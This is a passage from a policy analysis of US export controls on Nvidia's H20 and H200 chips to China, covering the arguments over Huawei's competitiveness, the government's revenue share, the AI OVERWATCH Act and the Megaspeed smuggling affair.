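The statement rests on an argument about software as well as chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own software platform, and moving a large project to another platform is slow and expensive. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, their engineers write for CUDA, their purchases help fund Nvidia's research, and Huawei has to compete for customers. If Washington bans the chips, those companies have to buy from Huawei. Their orders fund better Huawei chips, and their engineers improve Huawei's software until the company can sell the chips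 and software together abroad. Huang told investors in May 2025 that China would have AI with or without Nvidia, and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition would make them stronger in other countries.

Supporters of the sales often compare this with 5G, the mobile network technology. Huawei grew large in its home market and undercut its rivals abroad, and Washington then spent years persuading allies not to install Huawei's equipment. Sacks warned of a Global South "running on Huawei Cloud Matrix + Deep Seek" within five years. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since the United States had no leading maker of mobile network equipment, while Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Huawei also has trouble making enough AI chips.

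Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, criticised the H200 approval as "haphazard and transactional" but agreed with Nvidia that adoption matters, saying the contest would come down to "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025)).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and its affiliate the Center for Data Innovation have defended the sales most consistently. Michael Brown, the ITIF signatory of ARI's July letter, takes a different position. In *Allowing Nvidia’s H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*, Castro called the return of the H20 "a welcome course correction" and warned that restrictions risked losing market share to Huawei. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*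 (2025) goes further in arguing that American bans speed up China's chip industry, because buyers who would prefer American products have to finance Chinese ones.

On 12 November, Castro (2026) argued again, in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, that broad limits would weaken American chipmakers. Reports of an alleged Chinese espionage operation targeting Nvidia had fuelled calls for tighter controls. Castro accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, but prefers to do so through targeted enforcement. According to Castro, Beijing wants to build a domestic industry, but Chinese companies still seek Nvidia's best chips, sometimes through data centres abroad.

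The claim about research is weak because Nvidia is profitable enough to pay its engineers without Chinese sales. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and its operating profit was $77.5 billion. The claim about American manufacturing is also weak for the H200, since Taiwanese factories make it, but the argument about Huawei is more serious.

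### How strong a competitor Huawei is

Trump approved H200 sales to China after concluding that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the deliberations who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that officials had considered options from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei. They focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and judged that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips.

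Moolenaar challenged this reasoning in a 12 December letter to the Commerce Department, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which he chairs. He wrote that Huawei matches the Nvidia system only by using more than five times as many chips, and that total computing power matters more than the performance of one server.

That comparison is with Blackwell, but the government was approving the H200. By commonly reported figures, a 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H200 about 990 trillion. The White House was therefore roughly right that Huawei had a chip in the same class, although the H200 has about 50% more memory bandwidth. The number of chips Huawei can make matters more than how each one performs.

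Estimates of Huawei's chip production differ widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year, a figure Moolenaar used in his July letter (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). In December, White House officials reportedly expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. In computing speed, 200,000 of Huawei's 910Cs equal about 158,000 H200s, so the 890,000 H200s allowed under the cap would equal more than five times Huawei's output. If Huawei made two million 910Cs, the H200s would equal a little over half its output.

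Moolenaar doubted the higher figure because the 910C was not a fully Chinese product. The research firm TechInsights had found that the chip's critical components came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC made nearly three million processors for the 910C through a Huawei shell company before the Commerce Department intervened. Each 910C contains two of these processors, so that supply would be enough for at most 1.5 million chips. After that, Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories, which have struggled to make the chip's processors and memory at scale.

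Prices since then suggest that China remains short of good chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Buyers would have little reason to pay that if Huawei could sell them enough equivalent hardware. James concluded in August that Chinese chipmakers had already cornered their home market. That is compatible with a shortage, since they can win most of the legal sales in a protected market without meeting all of its demand.

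In July, Moolenaar proposed tying the export limit to Chinese capability, so that American companies could sell chips slightly better than those China makes itself. The proposal reflects part of Nvidia's market-share argument, but it would probably have excluded the H20, which he considered far better than anything China could make in quantity.

### How China responded

The US government promised in July 2025 to license the H20, but few sales followed. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" security risks and then discouraged purchases. In September they barred the largest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, although Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth by April.

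ARI saw China's ban on buying Nvidia's AI chips as proof that Chinese demand was unreliable. MacKenzie said in *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia AI chips* that American technology companies had always run "serious risks" when they relied on Chinese buyers. MacKenzie also reported that Cass had made a similar prediction in July. Cass said American companies had transferred technology to China in the hope of a lasting foothold, and were "duped, and then discarded" once China had its own alternatives. The parallel is imperfect because selling a finished chip doesn't teach the buyer how to make one. But Beijing turned buyers away even before domestic suppliers could replace what Nvidia offered, which is worse for Nvidia's strategy than Cass predicted.

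ITIF draws the opposite lesson from the same events. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so in ITIF's view the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted". This explains why Beijing might welcome a ban, but permission from Washington can't win back the market for Nvidia if the Chinese government keeps the chips out anyway.

The Chinese debate supports part of Nvidia's argument, because it suggests that Beijing takes the threat of dependence seriously enough to resist it. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach describe warnings in official media that CUDA locks customers in and that imported chips could crowd out domestic ones, which are the effects Nvidia promises Washington. Commentators also worried that the United States could cut off supply again, as it had recently done with the H20 restriction of April 2025, which ARI had applauded.

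In January 2026, just as BIS was clearing the way for H200 sales to China, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip was "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told companies to stop ordering it, according to CSIS. Beijing later authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the companies did not immediately place orders. The block is evidence against the idea that American approval alone keeps China on American technology. It has less bearing on ARI's supply argument, since chips that China refuses can still go to other buyers, unless Nvidia has already used scarce capacity to make them.

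ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In early November, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that several major internet companies had each received about as many. If "several" means three to six, known deliveries to the mainland total 30,000 to 60,000 chips, or 3% to 7% of the cap. Nobody has published a full count, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping.

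About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to Reuters' sources cited by AsiaOne. If that is right, it is the best evidence yet for ARI's supply argument, since American companies could have used those chips.

But the estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, that many chips would cost $15 billion, over six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. They would also make up more than 90% of the maximum number BIS could have approved for Nvidia, after subtracting AMD's three known licences for 225,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

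Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The orders support Nvidia's claim that China's largest technology companies still want American chips, but they also suggest that Nvidia could keep a large business there without the H200. It is unclear whether Beijing will let the cards in. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

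## The government's share of the revenue and the fight in Congress

When the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets. A month later, Trump also asked for a share of the revenue. By his own account, reported in the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), he wanted 20%, and Huang talked him down to 15%.

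### Trading a security control for money or concessions

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, argued that if the sales endanger the country, the government should ban them, not profit from them. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) calls the choice "all-in or all-out", because a 15% levy does not make a dangerous chip safer. It also predicts that the deal will weaken Washington's negotiating position with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which have given up Chinese business at American request.

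"All-in or all-out" is too strict as a general rule. BIS routinely attaches conditions to licences, and a government may reasonably accept a small risk to reduce a larger one. American weapons makers need rare earth magnets, so the July bargain at least exchanged one security interest for another, although Beijing also learned from it that its own export restrictions can loosen American ones. Taking cash for licences is harder to defend. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, warned that it gives agencies a budgetary reason to issue licences that harm security.

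The government's share of the revenue would be small compared with US defence spending. If Nvidia sold all 890,000 H200s allowed under the January 2026 cap at an assumed price of $25,000 each, a 25% share would bring in about $5.6 billion, less than 0.5% of the $1.2 trillion defence bill now before Congress. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that risking security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget".

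These objections came from others; ARI does not appear to have taken a public position on the revenue share. Its statements on trade concessions have been inconsistent. In an April 2025 letter, Carson listed leverage in trade talks among the benefits of restricting the H20, but he also signed the July letter, which stated, "This is not a question of trade."

A restriction gives a negotiator leverage only if the other side believes it might be lifted. ARI could answer that it wanted the control for security reasons, that leverage was a side benefit, and that it never proposed giving the control up. But with its April argument, ARI invited the bargain that the administration had made by July and that the July signatories condemned.

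### Whether the government could lawfully take a share

Two legal provisions are obstacles to the government taking a share of the revenue. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State".

The fee ban seems to cover a payment that Trump described as the price of "a release" from the restrictions. However, a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*) that the licences did not list the deal as a condition. Some of the bureau's lawyers had learned of it from the news. If the payment is a condition of the licence, it looks like a forbidden fee, but if it isn't, it is hard to see what obliges Nvidia to pay. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at Commerce under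 Biden, called the legal authority "murky" even for a side deal.

Scissors thought the payment was plainly an export tax, whatever the government called it. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) supports that view. The court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the port. A percentage of chip revenue is likewise unrelated to the cost of handling a licence.

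The government has a possible answer for the H20. Taiwanese factories make the chip, and one shipped directly from Taiwan to China is arguably never exported "from any State."

For the H200, the administration chose a 25% import tariff, which has a firmer legal basis than a licence fee because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. The government can charge the tariff because the chips stop at an American laboratory before they are re-exported. But that stop also brings them into a state, so a court could decide that a tariff aimed only at re-exports is an export tax, which the Constitution bans.

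A court is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Harrell pointed out that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay and so would probably not sue, though he expected other exporters to sue if such charges became routine.

Six Senate Democrats, Mark Warner, Chuck Schumer, Jack Reed, Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons and Elizabeth Warren, protested on 15 August 2025. In their letter, they called the government's 15% share "in effect, a commission on a sale" to America's main competitor (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal*, 2025). They gave the administration a week to explain how it had negotiated the share, what law allowed it, and how the administration would collect and spend the money.

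The administration defended the sales more than the legal basis for taking a share of the revenue. Trump said the H20 was obsolete and that the country deserved something for letting Nvidia sell it. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Nvidia also avoided the legal question, saying, "We follow rules the U.S. government sets for our participation in worldwide markets."

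It is unclear whether the Treasury received any of the 15%. Nvidia told investors in late August 2025 that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The company sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, so the government's share of those sales would have been $7.5 million at most. The H200 tariff could have raised much more. Applied to all $2.4 billion of the licensed sales that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter, it would come to $600 million, or somewhat less if customs officials valued the chips below their sale price.

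### The AI OVERWATCH Act

After the GAIN AI Act was dropped from the 2025 defence bill, opponents of the sales turned to the rules for arms sales as a model. Since 1976, presidents have had to notify Congress before approving major arms sales. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced on 19 December 2025, the government would have to notify Congress before approving an export of advanced chips to China or another adversary, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The bill covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

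Moolenaar and five other Republican committee or subcommittee chairmen cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act. ARI endorsed it from the start, alongside American Compass and FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Carson said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) that AI chips were "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports".

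The power to block a sale is weak because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks Congress's real influence comes earlier, when officials consult committees in private and withdraw or change a sale that would meet opposition. That depends on goodwill, which an administration opposed to the bill may not show. The notice would still have made public what BIS kept confidential for most of 2026.

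The House Foreign Affairs Committee strengthened the bill before passing it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. The new text would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips and keep the notice procedure for the H200. It would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April, with two more senators from each party. Banks cited military superiority, while Warren feared that China would copy American technology and put its makers out of business, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Warner had attacked the H200 approval but was not an original sponsor.

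The Senate bill, published as the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), sorts chips by the same measures as the export rules:

- Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more are "restricted", and BIS must refuse every licence. This covers the B200 but not the H200.
- Most chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 are also restricted, at much lower thresholds. This would stop Nvidia from selling a reduced Blackwell such as the proposed B30A.
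- Other chips are "covered" if they have, for example, a TPP of at least 4,800 or memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies on both counts and the H20 on its bandwidth.

Under the lower thresholds, a new chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 and about 2.9 points of TPP per square millimetre would fall just below every limit for mandatory refusal. Nvidia could therefore design another chip like the H20, although the chip would still have to go through the procedure for covered chips.

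That procedure would have come close to banning H200 sales to China in practice, although the bill formally allowed BIS to license them. Thirty days before approving a licence, BIS would have had to certify to Congress that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly. It would also have had to certify that the sale would not harm America's lead in installed computing power. The first condition would probably have ruled out Alibaba and Tencent, because they are on the Pentagon's list. The second, if read strictly, could hardly ever have been met, because any H200 sent to China narrows that lead.

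The version that went into the annual defence bill in July is milder. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. For less advanced ones, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale does not undermine American supply, violate existing controls on buyers and uses, or help unauthorised users access the chips remotely. BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent under the existing controls, so certifying compliance with those controls should be much easier than certifying that a buyer will never help the army.

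| Version | Blackwell | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Notice to Congress and 30-day review | Notice to Congress and 30-day review |
| House committee, January 2026 | Ban for at least two years | Notice and 30-day review; existing licences cancelled |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Ban | Strict certification 30 days before each licence; existing licences cancelled |
| Defence bill, July 2026 | Ban for 18 months | Case-by-case licences after a milder certification |

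The defence bill would therefore affect H200 sales but not ban them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington would keep licensing the chip case by case, and Congress would have 30 days to block individual licences. Banks's office describes the measure as writing the administration's H200 rule into law. Its summary does not mention cancelling existing licences, the part of earlier versions that would have hurt H200 sales most.

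ARI endorsed this version as well. In its July 2026 announcement, Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, ARI described the act as strengthening the policy that keeps advanced American chips out of China, but did not mention that the H200 would remain available. The bill would leave H200 licensing in place, although ARI has opposed sales of the chip since December 2025. ARI may reasonably have preferred a firm Blackwell ban to no law at all.

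### The other export bills and the lobbying

The defence package contains two other bills that ARI supports. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward and protect people who report smuggling. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, and Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* quotes Gastfriend urging the House to follow. ARI also backed the White House's request for another $215 million for BIS, as Rocco wrote in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*.

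Opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act had organised before the House committee voted. Within two days in January, about a dozen conservative influencers posted strikingly similar attacks on it, and two of the posts contained the same typing error. Some claimed that the bill, which Republicans wrote, would let the House Democratic leader approve chip sales to China. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions", but Khawam reports no proof of who funded the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it. David Sacks opposed the bill openly, replying "Correct" to a post that called it an attack on presidential authority.

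In September, Nvidia and AMD were still pressing the administration to remove or soften the measures in the defence bill, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?"

That same day, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker who needed to approve them. As of 5 December, the measures were not yet law.

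### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed affair

Scott's support came amid a smuggling scandal. Smugglers typically buy restricted chips through a company in another country and send them to China without permission, whereas the licensed H200 sales that ARI opposes are to buyers that BIS has approved.

ARI had also campaigned on smuggling, and called for a congressional hearing on Nvidia in August 2025. The Justice Department has brought an indictment over the alleged diversion of more than $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, according to FDD Action (2026). If prosecutors are right, those servers were worth about as much as all the licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia reported selling to China in its latest quarter, though the servers' value includes other costly parts.

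The scandal of autumn 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Lawmakers suspect that it diverted some of them to China. They have also questioned Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). These are allegations, and federal investigators are still examining whether anyone unlawfully rerouted chips.

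Huang resigned over the affair but was back as chief executive by the end of November, after Trump vouched for him (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). In the meantime, the Commerce Department had issued its rule of 16 November, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal. The rule aims to limit diversion and the remote use of American chips by Chinese companies, which can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing anything. It did not signal a wider retreat from the sales. Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

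House investigators questioned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for more than 11 hours behind closed doors on 1 December. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee in public that he believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. Huang now accepts that smuggling happens, but his statement does not establish that Nvidia took part.

Huang testified in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of passing them on to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. This testimony concerns what Nvidia and Huang believed, so it could be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips. He also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. He announced a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software called Fleet Intelligence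 to help detect smuggling.

Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott promised a "quest for facts, not a witch hunt" and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. The hearing left open how many chips had reached China and by what routes, questions that McGuire takes up in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

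The affair helped the bills that ARI supports, but evidence of smuggling supports tracking chips and rewarding informants more directly than it supports restricting H200 licences, because smugglers do not apply for licences. Nvidia's defenders could argue that legal sales reduce the demand for smuggled chips. ARI's side could answer that if Nvidia and BIS could not tell where chips sold in Singapore ended up, they are unlikely to do better with chips sold in China.
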